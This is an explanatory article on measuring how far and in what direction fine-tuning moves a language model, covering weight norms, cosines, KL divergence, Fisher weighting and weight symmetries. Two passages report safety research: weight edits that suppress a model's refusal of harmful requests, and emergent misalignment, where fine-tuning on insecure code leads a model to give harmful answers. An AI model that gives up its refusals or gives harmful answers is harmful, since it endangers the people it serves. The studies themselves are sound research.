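# Fine-tuning as movement: measuring how far, and in which direction, training takes a model from its starting point

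## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning moves a model?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that already works. A developer trains a finished language model on something narrower, such as medical questions or polite conversation, and gets a second model with the same architecture but somewhat different values for its parameters, or weights. These are the numbers inside the network, and a large language model has billions of them. Each parameter in one model has a counterpart in the other, so anyone with both files can subtract one list of values from the other. The difference has a length and a direction, which is why researchers talk about fine-tuning as movement.

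### Where the numbers come from

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic, and most of its parameters are multipliers or offsets in that chain. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps. At each step, a program scores the model's output on some examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would improve the score, and adjusts them all at once.

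Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) follows one open model, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, through its saved copies, or checkpoints. The model has 16 layers and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Pretraining made up most of its training, and a shorter stage called "mid-training" then produced a base model that developers could build other models from.

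Fine-tuning proper usually takes one of two forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers included in the data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a second model or a checking program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call this kind of training on-policy when the current version of the model writes the answers. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) used both forms on the same five models. Its supervised runs took 1,024 steps on questions with ready-made answers. Its RL runs took about 420 steps and used only the prompts from a dataset of conversations. The model wrote the replies, and a separate reward model scored them.

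Subtraction requires published checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning, and many models have both. *Coopshift* (2026) lists 21 public checkpoints from seven lineages, each with a base model, a supervised version and a version with further training on preferences or rewards. However, the listed supervised version of SmolLM2, a small open model, is documented as fine-tuned from a variant with a longer context window, not from the published base. Subtracting the published base would therefore also include whatever training separates that variant from the base.

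### A model as a point

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Seven billion numbers fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, but the formulas for length and angle stay the same. The displacement is the end point minus the starting point. Take a toy model with three parameters, and two fine-tunes of it:

| | Parameters | Displacement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
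| Starting model | (20, 10, −20) | | |
| Fine-tune A | (24, 12, −16) | (4, 2, 4) | 6 |
| Fine-tune B | (22, 8, −19) | (2, −2, 1) | 3 |

By the Pythagorean theorem, a vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A, this is √(16 + 4 + 16) = 6. The starting parameters have a length of 30, so A's relative change is 6/30, or 20%, and B's is 10%.

A went twice as far as B. Whether they went the same way is a matter for the cosine similarity, which multiplies the two displacements entry by entry, adds up the products (this sum is the dot product) and divides by both lengths:

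(4×2 + 2×(−2) + 4×1) / (6 × 3) = 8/18 ≈ 0.44

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite, so A and B point in partly the same direction, about 64 degrees apart. A cosine of 0.44 would be unremarkable in three dimensions, but two random directions in seven billion dimensions have a typical cosine of around 0.00001, so here it would be strong evidence that the two fine-tunes had something in common.

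The cosine depends on whether it compares parameters or displacements. The cosine between A's parameters and the starting parameters is 0.98. Almost any fine-tune will score close to 1 on this comparison, because the starting weights dominate both lists of parameters. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, reports such cosines between base and instruction-tuned models alongside the relative change, partly because doubling every weight would leave the cosine at exactly 1.

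### Matrices, singular values and LoRA

Real models keep most of their parameters in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Each layer has several. The part of the displacement that belongs to one matrix is its update matrix, written ΔW. *POME* (2025) writes this layer by layer as fine-tuned weights = pretrained weights + ΔW. The length of an update matrix is called its Frobenius norm, and it is calculated by applying Pythagoras to all the entries, as in the toy example. To get one length for the whole model, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) squares the norms of the update matrices, adds them and takes the square root. For cosines, it unrolls the matrices into one long vector, and the calculation is then the same as in the toy example, with more entries.

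Unrolling a matrix into a list hides some of its structure. Consider the update with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). It triples the first component of an input and leaves the second unchanged. Every matrix similarly maps a set of perpendicular input directions to a set of perpendicular output directions, scaling each by some amount. These amounts are the singular values (here 3 and 1), and the directions are the singular directions. The square root of the sum of the squared singular values is the Frobenius norm, here √10. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. A rank-1 update changes the output along a single direction, whatever the input, while a high-rank update can change it along many. The principal directions of the starting weights are the singular directions with the largest singular values, and we can check whether an update falls along them or avoids them.

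Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the rank of the update during training. It freezes the starting matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product is the update: ΔW = (α/r)BA, where r caps the rank and α is a scaling constant. *On-Policy Distillation* uses r = 16 and α = 32, so the product is multiplied by 2. For a square matrix 2,048 on a side, the hidden size of OLMo 2 1B, the two thin matrices at r = 16 hold 65,536 numbers, against 4.2 million in the full matrix. Their product is still full-sized and can change every entry. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (Nylund, Gururangan and Smith, 2023) therefore merges the LoRA weights into the base model before subtracting the starting weights, which puts updates from LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning in the same space.

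### Weights, outputs and activations

So far, "the model moved" has meant that its weights changed. People also use the phrase in two other senses, and mixing up the three causes a lot of confusion.

In *weight space*, we compare parameters in matching positions, which requires only the two model files and no text. In *output space*, we compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token on the same prompts. If the starting model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after some prompt and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.6, the model has moved on that prompt, though it may not have moved on another. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. In *activation space*, we compare activations, the numbers that a model computes inside its layers. Glass and colleagues run two sets of prompts through one model, average the activations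 at a chosen layer for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Running one set of prompts through two models and subtracting the averages in the same way gives the shift that fine-tuning produced at that layer.

A model produces activations, like outputs, only when given an input. This creates a practical problem for the method in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (2026), which starts from a desired shift in a model's activations, with one row of numbers per sample of text or image. This table can't be added directly to the model's weights, so the method runs a separate regression for each layer involved to find the weight update, ΔW, that best reproduces the shift on those samples.

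A control experiment by Wang shows most plainly how different the spaces are. The hidden units in one block of a network have no natural order, so one can shuffle them, provided the incoming and outgoing weights follow the same shuffle. Wang did this to a block of Qwen2.5-1.5B with 8,960 such units. The block's outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, but the cosine between its weights and those of the instruction-tuned version dropped from about 1.000 to 0.002. The weight measure therefore placed the block in an unrelated position even though its outputs had not moved.

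Subtracting a starting model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version makes sense because fine-tuning begins with the starting model's ordering of units. The 1.000 before the shuffle is good evidence that ordinary post-training leaves that ordering alone. Weight distances between two models trained separately from scratch would be meaningless, because their units have no reason to line up.

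For very small moves there is even a formula that links the spaces. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ on input x, and θ₀ for the starting parameters. Then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where the last term, the gradient, records how sensitive the output is to each parameter at the starting point. If this held throughout fine-tuning, the change in output would be a dot product with the displacement, and doubling the displacement would double the change. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, checked it on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned on eight image tasks, then put the real displacements into the approximate formula in place of the real network. Accuracy on the tasks came out significantly lower at every model size they tried. So even an ordinary fine-tune can go too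 far for the straight-line approximation, and a measurement in one space is at best a rough guide to another.

### How far from the start, and how far towards a goal

A distance also needs a reference point. With the starting model as the *baseline*, the distance is how far the model has moved, which is 6 for A and 3 for B. It doesn't measure the direction of that movement, so it can miss large differences between runs. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), a study of models that search video, adding a term to the training objective changed the direction of the weight update but left its size about the same, so the two runs would look nearly identical if compared only by their norms.

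With a *target*, the measurement says how much of the way the model has covered. The target might be another model's weights, an intended change in outputs, or the undoing of an earlier edit. Call the displacement d, and call the vector from the starting point to the target t. The fraction covered is the projection

(d · t) / ‖t‖²

where ‖t‖ is the length of t. Whatever remains of d after taking out that fraction of t is the sideways part, perpendicular to the target direction.

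Suppose B is the target and A is the model under study. The dot product is 8 and ‖t‖² is 9, so A has covered 8/9, or 89%, of the distance to B along the target direction. That part of A's displacement is 0.89 × (2, −2, 1) = (1.78, −1.78, 0.89). Subtracting it from the full displacement, (4, 2, 4), leaves a sideways part of (2.22, 3.78, 3.11), with a length of about 5.4. The 89% doesn't measure this sideways movement, which leaves A √29 ≈ 5.4 away from B, farther than the starting model, which was 3 away.

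*Refresh or Realize?* (Chen, Zheng and Li, 2026) gives a general formula for the distance left to the target. If a is the fraction covered and o is the length of the sideways part divided by ‖t‖, then the remaining distance, also divided by ‖t‖, is √((1 − a)² + o²). A model gets closer to its target only when the gain along the target direction outweighs the sideways drift. The paper studies an image generator whose training procedure works out, at every step, how the generated images should change, and then adjusts the weights. All the images share these weights, so no image can move exactly as the procedure specifies. Early in training the motion was mostly sideways, and the generator needed about sixteen steps towards a fixed target before it was any closer than when it began. At a later checkpoint, going from one step to 32 raised the fraction covered 24-fold, while the distance moved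 grew only fourfold. The paper measures these displacements in image features rather than in weights, but the formula applies to both.

Fine-tuning can move a model toward a target in behaviour without moving it toward the corresponding target in weight space. Glass and colleagues edited the weights of their models to suppress a behaviour (in one case, refusing harmful requests) and then fine-tuned them. On average, fine-tuning moved the weights about 0.4% of the way back to their original values along the edited direction. The behaviour still partly returned in some runs, so those models must have recovered it through other changes to their weights.

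Sometimes the target is the point another model reached in training. Suppose a "student" model trains to match the outputs of a "teacher" that began from the same weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates a theorem that the student's first step has a positive projection on the teacher's displacement if the outputs reveal enough about how the teacher changed. The theorem covers only that first step. Once the teacher is far from the shared start, many different displacements produce similar outputs, and the student's later steps may go in other directions.

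### Where the idea came from

Researchers were projecting training runs onto lines before fine-tuning language models was common. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) draws a straight line from a network's random starting point to its trained solution, and splits each intermediate position in training into a coordinate along the line and a remainder perpendicular to it. Training did not follow the line, although for seven models the error mostly fell smoothly along it. The paper also cautions that in high dimensions even a random walk traces the same regular curve when plotted this way, so the plot's shape carries little information. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) later found that the more favorable results were specific to MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, and that on larger tasks the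 network performed at chance along most of the line.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) penalizes a network for moving away from a useful starting point, so that it can learn a new task without losing an old one. The paper describes the penalty as a spring that anchors each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs for parameters that matter more to the old task. When all the springs were equally stiff, the network retained more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly. The method reflects an early recognition that moving a model the same distance in different directions can do different amounts of damage to what it has already learned.

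Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued for penalizing a model's distance from its pretrained starting point. The standard penalty at the time, weight decay, is (α/2)‖w‖², half a constant times the squared length of the parameter vector, and so pulls every weight towards zero. This is reasonable for a randomly initialized network, but it steadily pulls a pretrained network away from what pretraining achieved. They replaced it with (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖², where w⁰ is the pretrained model. In the toy example, weight decay gives the starting model a penalty of 450α, while their penalty is zero for the starting model, 18α for A and 4.5α for B. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, statisticians had been shrinking estimates towards chosen values for decades. The penalty remains in use; *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*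 (2026) applies it to full fine-tuning and credits them.

In all of this work, the displacement was something to keep small. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) named it the task vector and used it to edit models. The task vector is the subtraction from the toy example, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, fine-tuned weights minus pretrained weights. It can be added to any model θ of the same architecture to form θ + λτ, where λ sets how much of the task vector to apply. Adding it to the pretrained model with λ = 1 returns the fine-tuned model exactly, and a negative λ moves the pretrained model in the opposite direction, away from the task.

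## How is the distance measured, and why do measures disagree?

Reducing a displacement with billions of entries to one number always loses information, and which information is lost depends on the measure. Two researchers using different measures can therefore compare the same pair of fine-tunes correctly and still disagree about which one moved further.

### Length

The displacement δ has Euclidean length ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). For a single update matrix, this is the Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of model merging, lists such distances for ten fine-tunes of one model. The starting weights had a norm of 1,427.2, and the first fine-tune moved 6.34 away from them. Any two of the ten end points are between 6.5 and 7.8 apart. This suggests that the displacements partly share a direction, because two perpendicular moves of 6.34 would end almost 9 apart. The first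 two fine-tunes are 6.67 apart, so the cosine between their displacements is about 0.45 if both moved equally far.

The figure 6.34 means little for any other architecture. If every parameter changes by the same small amount, the distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times the size shows twice the distance. *Task Alignment* (2026) can compare raw norms across two collections of fine-tuned image models only because all the models share an architecture. The largest norm among 20 tasks in one collection was 2.79, and the smallest among four tasks in the other was 12.

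Relative change corrects for size by dividing by the norm of the starting weights:

ρ = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F

This ratio is 0.44% for the first *Altair-Nidhogg* fine-tune, and *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports 9.8% for the supervised stage of OLMo 2 1B. Such figures also depend on the averaging method. Wang computes the ratio for each matrix in a block and takes the mean, so a small matrix counts as much as a large one. Dividing the whole model's displacement by the whole model's norm makes large matrices count more.

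Neither length depends on how an update spreads over a matrix's singular directions. The spectral norm, ‖ΔW‖₂, does. It is the update's largest singular value, which is the most the update can change the output for an input of length 1. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry gives an update with a Frobenius norm of 0.316 and a spectral norm of 0.01. Adding 0.316 to a single entry instead gives the same Frobenius norm but a spectral norm of 0.316, about 32 times as large. But the spectral norm leaves out every singular value except the largest, and the input that triggers the largest change may never occur in practice.

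Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, tested whether the size of an update alone determines how much it disturbs a matrix. They fine-tuned seven models built for satellite data, then replaced each update with random numbers scaled to the same Frobenius norm. For both versions, they measured how well the 32 leading singular directions of each matrix were preserved, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the real updates, the average was 0.39 in attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, and 0.37 in MLP layers, which process each position separately. With the random updates, the averages were 0.67 and 0.72. Real training had concentrated its changes in fewer directions, so it disturbed the leading ones more than random updates of the same size did. One model, Presto, showed the opposite pattern, but its matrices are only 128 wide, so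 32 directions cover a quarter of the space.

A cruder measure is the share of changed entries, the number of parameters with δᵢ ≠ 0 divided by n. In the first *Altair-Nidhogg* fine-tune, 81% of the entries in the embeddings (the numbers that represent each input token) were identical to the last bit, compared with 6% or 7% in three sampled layers and 2% in the output head. This may be partly because embeddings for tokens absent from the training text get no updates from the data. Wang counted whole tensors, the named arrays in a weight file, and found only 2 of 339 unchanged between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. By that count, the *Altair-Nidhogg* embeddings would be changed, even though most of their entries were not. The share of changed entries also doesn't measure the size of the changes, and it depends on the number format, since a 16-bit file can round small changes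 away.

### Direction

The cosine similarity between two complete sets of weights mostly repeats the relative change. If the displacement is perpendicular to the starting weights, then

cos = 1/√(1 + ρ²) ≈ 1 − ρ²/2

so a model whose weights changed by 10% still scores 0.995, and one that changed by 1% scores 0.99995. A cosine above 0.99 between a base model and its fine-tune sounds like a strong result, but it is compatible with any perpendicular move of up to 14%, including a disastrous one. It adds something only when the displacement has a sizeable part along the weights themselves, as when training scales a matrix up or down.

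The cosine between two displacements is more useful, but it changes with the choice of starting point. *ACLArena* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning in four domains in sequence, starting with mathematics and then search. Measured from the base model, the search checkpoint had a cosine of 0.22 with the mathematics checkpoint and about 0.57 with the two later ones. But each checkpoint's displacement from the base model includes the changes made in earlier stages. When the paper compared only what each stage had added, no cosine exceeded 0.004 in size. The 0.22 therefore reflects the shared mathematics stage, and its value depends on how far each stage moved the model. Since the stages are nearly perpendicular, it implies that the search stage moved the model about 4.4 times as far as the mathematics stage.

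The cosine also ignores length. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) tries to identify which tasks help each other in training. It found that the cosine rated many unrelated tasks as similar, so it used measures based on the model's output probabilities instead.

### Change in the outputs

KL divergence compares those probabilities directly. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines it for whole answers. For a prompt x and two models p and q,

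KL(p‖q) = average of log [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ] over answers y that p generates

and a second average, over prompts, gives one number for the pair of models. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

The order of the models matters because KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of "Paris" after some prompt from 0.9 to 0.6, and we group all other tokens as one alternative. With the starting model first, the KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 nats, compared with 0.31 nats when the fine-tuned model is first.

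The gap is much wider if fine-tuning instead makes the model all but certain of "Paris" and cuts the probability of the alternatives from 0.1 to one in a billion. With the starting model first, the KL is 1.75 nats, and it rises without limit as that probability shrinks further. With the fine-tuned model first, it is 0.105 nats and has almost no room to rise, because the fine-tuned model practically never generates the answers it has lost. Putting the starting model first is therefore better for detecting lost answers, while putting the fine-tuned model first is better for detecting new answers to which the starting model gave very low probability.

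Both orders depend on the prompts, so a model that changed only its Portuguese will show no movement on English text. A way of estimating KL that takes less compute has the same limitation. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) record each model's log-probability for the same 10,000 texts, center the resulting lists, and estimate the KL as half the average squared difference between two lists. The earlier *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compared a version of this estimate with exact token-by-token values for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and found a correlation of 0.89 across texts. The estimate can't distinguish between the two orders because the squared difference is the same in both directions.

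Across 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the median KL divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text. For 50 popular models compared before and after rounding their weights to 8 bits, the median was 0.44. A model learns nothing from rounding, so a KL of this size is not on its own evidence of learning. Kishino and colleagues got consistent values when they drew different texts from the same collection, but did not examine how much the values would change with other kinds of text.

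### The link between weights and outputs

For small displacements, a formula connects the length of a move to its KL. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) goes through the standard derivation. Let θ be the starting parameters, and approximate the log-probability of an answer y after a small move δ:

log p(y; θ+δ) ≈ log p(y; θ) + δᵀs + ½ δᵀHδ

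Here s is the gradient of the log-probability, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Subtracting this from log p(y; θ) and averaging over answers from the starting model gives

KL ≈ −δᵀE[s] − ½ δᵀE[H]δ

where E stands for that average. The first term is zero. The average of s is the sum of p × (∇p/p) over all answers, which is the gradient of the total probability, and the total is always 1. Differentiating the same fact once more shows that −E[H] equals E[ssᵀ]. This last matrix is the Fisher information matrix, F, so

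KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

with an error that, as *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) notes, shrinks with the cube of the displacement. Halving a small displacement cuts the KL to about a quarter and the error to about an eighth.

Suppose a model has two parameters and F is diagonal, with entries 100 and 0.01. A move of 0.1 along the first axis gives ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats, and a move of 1 along the second gives ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 nats. The second move is ten times as long but changes the outputs only a hundredth as much. Weight-space distance and a KL estimate would therefore rank these two fine-tunes in opposite orders, even though both measurements are correct.

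Real networks have sensitive and insensitive directions partly because of how they produce probabilities. A model's last step turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. With two possible tokens, the Fisher value for the gap between their logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first. When the tokens are equally likely, at p = 0.5, widening the gap by 0.1 produces a KL of about 0.00125 nats. At p = 0.999, the same change produces about 0.000005 nats. Weights that only affect logits where one token is already near certain can therefore move a long way with almost no effect on KL.

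*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) applies the formula to the network's final activations. If fine-tuning shifts these activations by Δh, and the matrix W_U turns activations into logits, then the KL is about ½ Δhᵀ(W_U F W_Uᵀ)Δh, where F is now the Fisher matrix for the logits. So activation shifts of equal length, like weight changes of equal length, can have different effects on the outputs.

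That derivation puts the fine-tuned model first, whereas the one above puts the starting model first. *JuDi* (2026) shows that this makes no difference to second order, since expanding around the second model instead of the first also gives ½ δᵀFδ. Lowering the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.89 gives 0.00052 nats in one order and 0.00054 in the other, whereas the drop to 0.6 gave 0.23 and 0.31. A clear gap between the two values therefore suggests that the models are too far apart for the formula to be accurate.

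### Distances weighted by sensitivity

Based on the formula, we can measure a displacement δ as √(δᵀFδ), which gives more weight to movement in sensitive directions. *AlignMerge* (2025) uses this Fisher-weighted distance to keep a merged model close to one whose behavior the developers want to preserve. Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the same principle when they attached springs to parameters, setting each spring's stiffness from the diagonal of F.

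As a general ruler it has two drawbacks. The guarantee covers only small displacements, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tunes already travel too far for a straight-line approximation of the network. The other drawback is cost. F has a row and a column for every parameter, so for one matrix 2,048 on a side it has about 17.6 trillion entries, or 35 terabytes at 16 bits each. *OptRot* (2025), which tries to limit the damage from rounding weights, calls the full matrix intractable even for a single layer. It ignores interactions between layers and then splits each layer's F into two smaller factors. Replacing one of these with the identity matrix leaves a simple quantity: the average squared change in the layer's output,

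E‖ΔW x‖²

where x runs over the inputs that the layer receives on real text.

This last version shows why the distance a model's weights move can differ from how much its behavior changes. The update with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) changes the output by 3 for the input (1, 0) and by 1 for the input (0, 1). If the text only produces inputs of the second kind, the larger part of the update has no effect. Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, make a related objection to protecting a model's abilities by guarding the principal directions of its weights. These directions mark where the weights are large, which need not be where a given ability is active. When they taught a small model semantic parsing, blocking updates along the weights' main input directions preserved translation no better than ordinary fine-tuning did, while blocking the directions that translation text used kept it almost intact.

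### Moving the weights without changing the model

Kishino and colleagues found that weight distance grew much faster than KL late in the pretraining of the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared weight distance from the step-120,000 checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL between outputs grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps therefore meant about ten times the squared weight distance but only about 1.6 times the KL. The KL exponent ranged from 0.15 in the smallest model to 0.33 in the largest, so the difference in growth was smaller in bigger models. As a preliminary explanation, Kishino and colleagues suggest that training moves among many weight settings that produce the same outputs.

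Different parameter settings can compute the same function. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes 2·f(5x) + 4·f(x), where f is any fixed function. Its parameters are two input weights, (5, 1), and two output weights, (2, 4). Swapping the units gives (1, 5) and (4, 2), which compute 4·f(x) + 2·f(5x), the same function. The swap moves the parameters by √40 ≈ 6.3, or 93% of the original parameter vector's length, without changing the outputs. In a network with n hidden units, the units can be ordered in n × (n−1) × … × 1 ways that all give the same outputs.

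Wang's shuffle, which cut the cosine for one block's MLP weights to 0.002, was a reordering of this kind. Wang then tried two other changes that preserve a network's function. The first reordered the heads, which are parallel units within an attention layer, and reordered the matrix that combines their outputs to match. The second changed RMSNorm, a step that rescales the activations before they enter a layer and multiplies each channel by a learned weight. Wang multiplied each of these learned weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, then divided the weights applied to that channel in the next matrices by the same factor, so that the two changes cancelled out.

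| Attention weights, base model against instruction-tuned | As published | Heads reordered | Channels rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.9999 | 0.134 | 0.967 |
| Cosine, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9999 | 0.073 | 0.968 |
| Cosine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9994 | 0.152 | 0.943 |
| Relative distance, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0037 | 0.653 | 0.086 |
| Relative distance, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0050 | 0.681 | 0.085 |
| Relative distance, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0207 | 0.650 | 0.153 |

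Reordering heads badly distorts both measures. Rescaling channels barely lowers the cosine but multiplies the relative distance (here a symmetric version of the ratio) by 7 to 23. This is another reason Wang reports both figures.

The two kinds of symmetry cause different problems. Reordering requires a jump, which ordinary post-training doesn't appear to make. Rescaling is continuous, so training could rescale the weights a little at every step, and larger factors could move them arbitrarily far. Software can also rescale weights all at once. Some tools fold the RMSNorm weights into the next matrix when they convert a model, so comparing the converted file with the original would show a large displacement without any training.

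Fisher weighting handles the continuous case, rescaling. A small step along a rescaling leaves every probability unchanged, so δᵀFδ is zero in that direction. Fisher weighting does not handle reordering, where the displacement is too large for the formula to apply. Only a measure based on outputs gives zero for both rescaling and reordering.

### How large does a cosine have to be?

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first vector points along the first axis, and scale the second to length 1, their cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine therefore averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√n. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates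 that for text representations with 768 numbers, the standard deviation is 0.036 and more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108. A cosine of 0.05 would be unremarkable between two such representations, but between two displacements of a model with ten billion parameters it would be 5,000 times the typical size expected by chance.

The formula applies only to a single pair of random vectors, but people sometimes use it for statistics with a different chance level. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) asked whether LoRA training on Gemma-2-9B creates activation directions that the base model lacks. For each direction learned from the adapters' effects, the study took the highest cosine with any of 16,384 directions learned from the base model, in a space of 3,584 dimensions. These maximums averaged about 0.071, which the paper compares with a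 chance level of roughly zero and interprets as weak but real alignment. Zero is the chance level for a single comparison, but the highest of 16,384 random cosines in that space would be about 0.066, so chance would account for nearly all of the apparent alignment.

Some measures give unrelated matrices a similarity well above zero for other reasons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares matrices through the products WᵀW. The similarity between two of these products is never negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares, so random pairs can't average out to zero. The average for 1,000 pairs of random matrices was 0.143. The paper also calculates a second baseline that weights the random matrices by the model's real activations, because activations that vary mainly along a few directions can make unrelated matrices overlap more.

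Real displacements have the same problem as those activations. Any training on text pushes a model in ways that other training on text also pushes it, so two fine-tunes can agree far more than random vectors do without having learned anything in common. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, provides a clear example. Emergent misalignment is a phenomenon in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and computed the direction in weight space that most steeply raises the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The study then measured the cosine between this direction and various others:

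| Direction in weight space | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.000003 |
| Full weight changes of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| First training step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, framed as educational | 0.0179 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code, with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |

The misaligned models' cosines of around 0.003 correspond to an angle of 89.8 degrees, so only about 0.3% of the displacement's length lies along the direction in question. But these cosines are also hundreds of times larger than chance, since the random direction's cosines varied by only about 0.000009 from prompt to prompt. If random vectors were the only comparison, this would look like overwhelming evidence that the models had moved towards misalignment.

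The rest of the table rules that reading out. Harmless chat scored several times higher than the misaligned models, and text with mismatched prompts and answers scored about ten times higher. Nadaf concludes that the absolute level of these cosines carries no information about misalignment. The study instead compares the insecure code with its educational twin, using the same code and test prompts for both. The difference averaged 0.0014 and was positive in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The effect is small and was measured in a single model, but only the framing of the code differed between the two sides.

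## How far do models travel in practice?

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, usually moves the weights by roughly 1% to 16% of their length. Most of the figures below come from two papers. Wang (first column) averages the relative change over every tensor in a block, including the small ones. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (second column) uses only the attention and MLP matrices.

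| Base model, compared with its instruction-tuned version | All tensors in a block | Matrices only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1% | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.9% | |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | | 6.2% |
| SmolLM2-360M | | 7.6% |
| SmolLM2-135M | | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | |
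| Qwen3-0.6B | | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | |

Wang's cosines are above 0.99 in nearly every block, as they should be for moves this short.

Qwen2.5-0.5B's figures in the two columns differ by a factor of 1.7, which the averaging can explain. A Qwen2.5 block has 12 tensors: seven matrices, three bias vectors and two sets of norm weights. If the five small tensors barely move, the average over all 12 is about 7/12 of the average over the matrices, and 7/12 of 7.8% is 4.55%. Llama and Mistral blocks have no biases, so their factor is 7/9. The first column therefore understates movement more for the Qwen models than for the Llama models, which accounts for some of the gap between those families.

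The exact values also need some caution, because another table in Wang's paper gives different figures for three of these averages: 1.6% for Mistral, 0.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and 12.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. By those figures Mistral moved further than Qwen2.5-3B, which reverses their order.

Older releases varied more. Wang gives 5.2% for Llama-2-7B, 14% for the first Mistral 7B and 61% for the first Gemma 2B, so instruction tuning can move a model a long way. The stages of a single model's training can also differ greatly. In OLMo 2 1B, the supervised stage moved the weights by 9.8%, then preference training moved them by another 0.4% and reinforcement learning by 0.3%.

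### Continued pretraining goes much further

Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 base models and continued pretraining for a long time on code or mathematics. Wang compares four of them with their bases and finds mean cosines between 0.53 and 0.75, with the lowest for Math-1.5B. *Rank Measures* gives 0.20 to 0.60 for three such models.

The small tensors can also explain this difference. If all five keep a cosine of 1 and the seven matrices average c, then Wang's 0.526 for Math-1.5B means (7c + 5)/12 = 0.526, so c is about 0.19. That is close to the 0.20 at the bottom of the other paper's range, which is probably for the same model.

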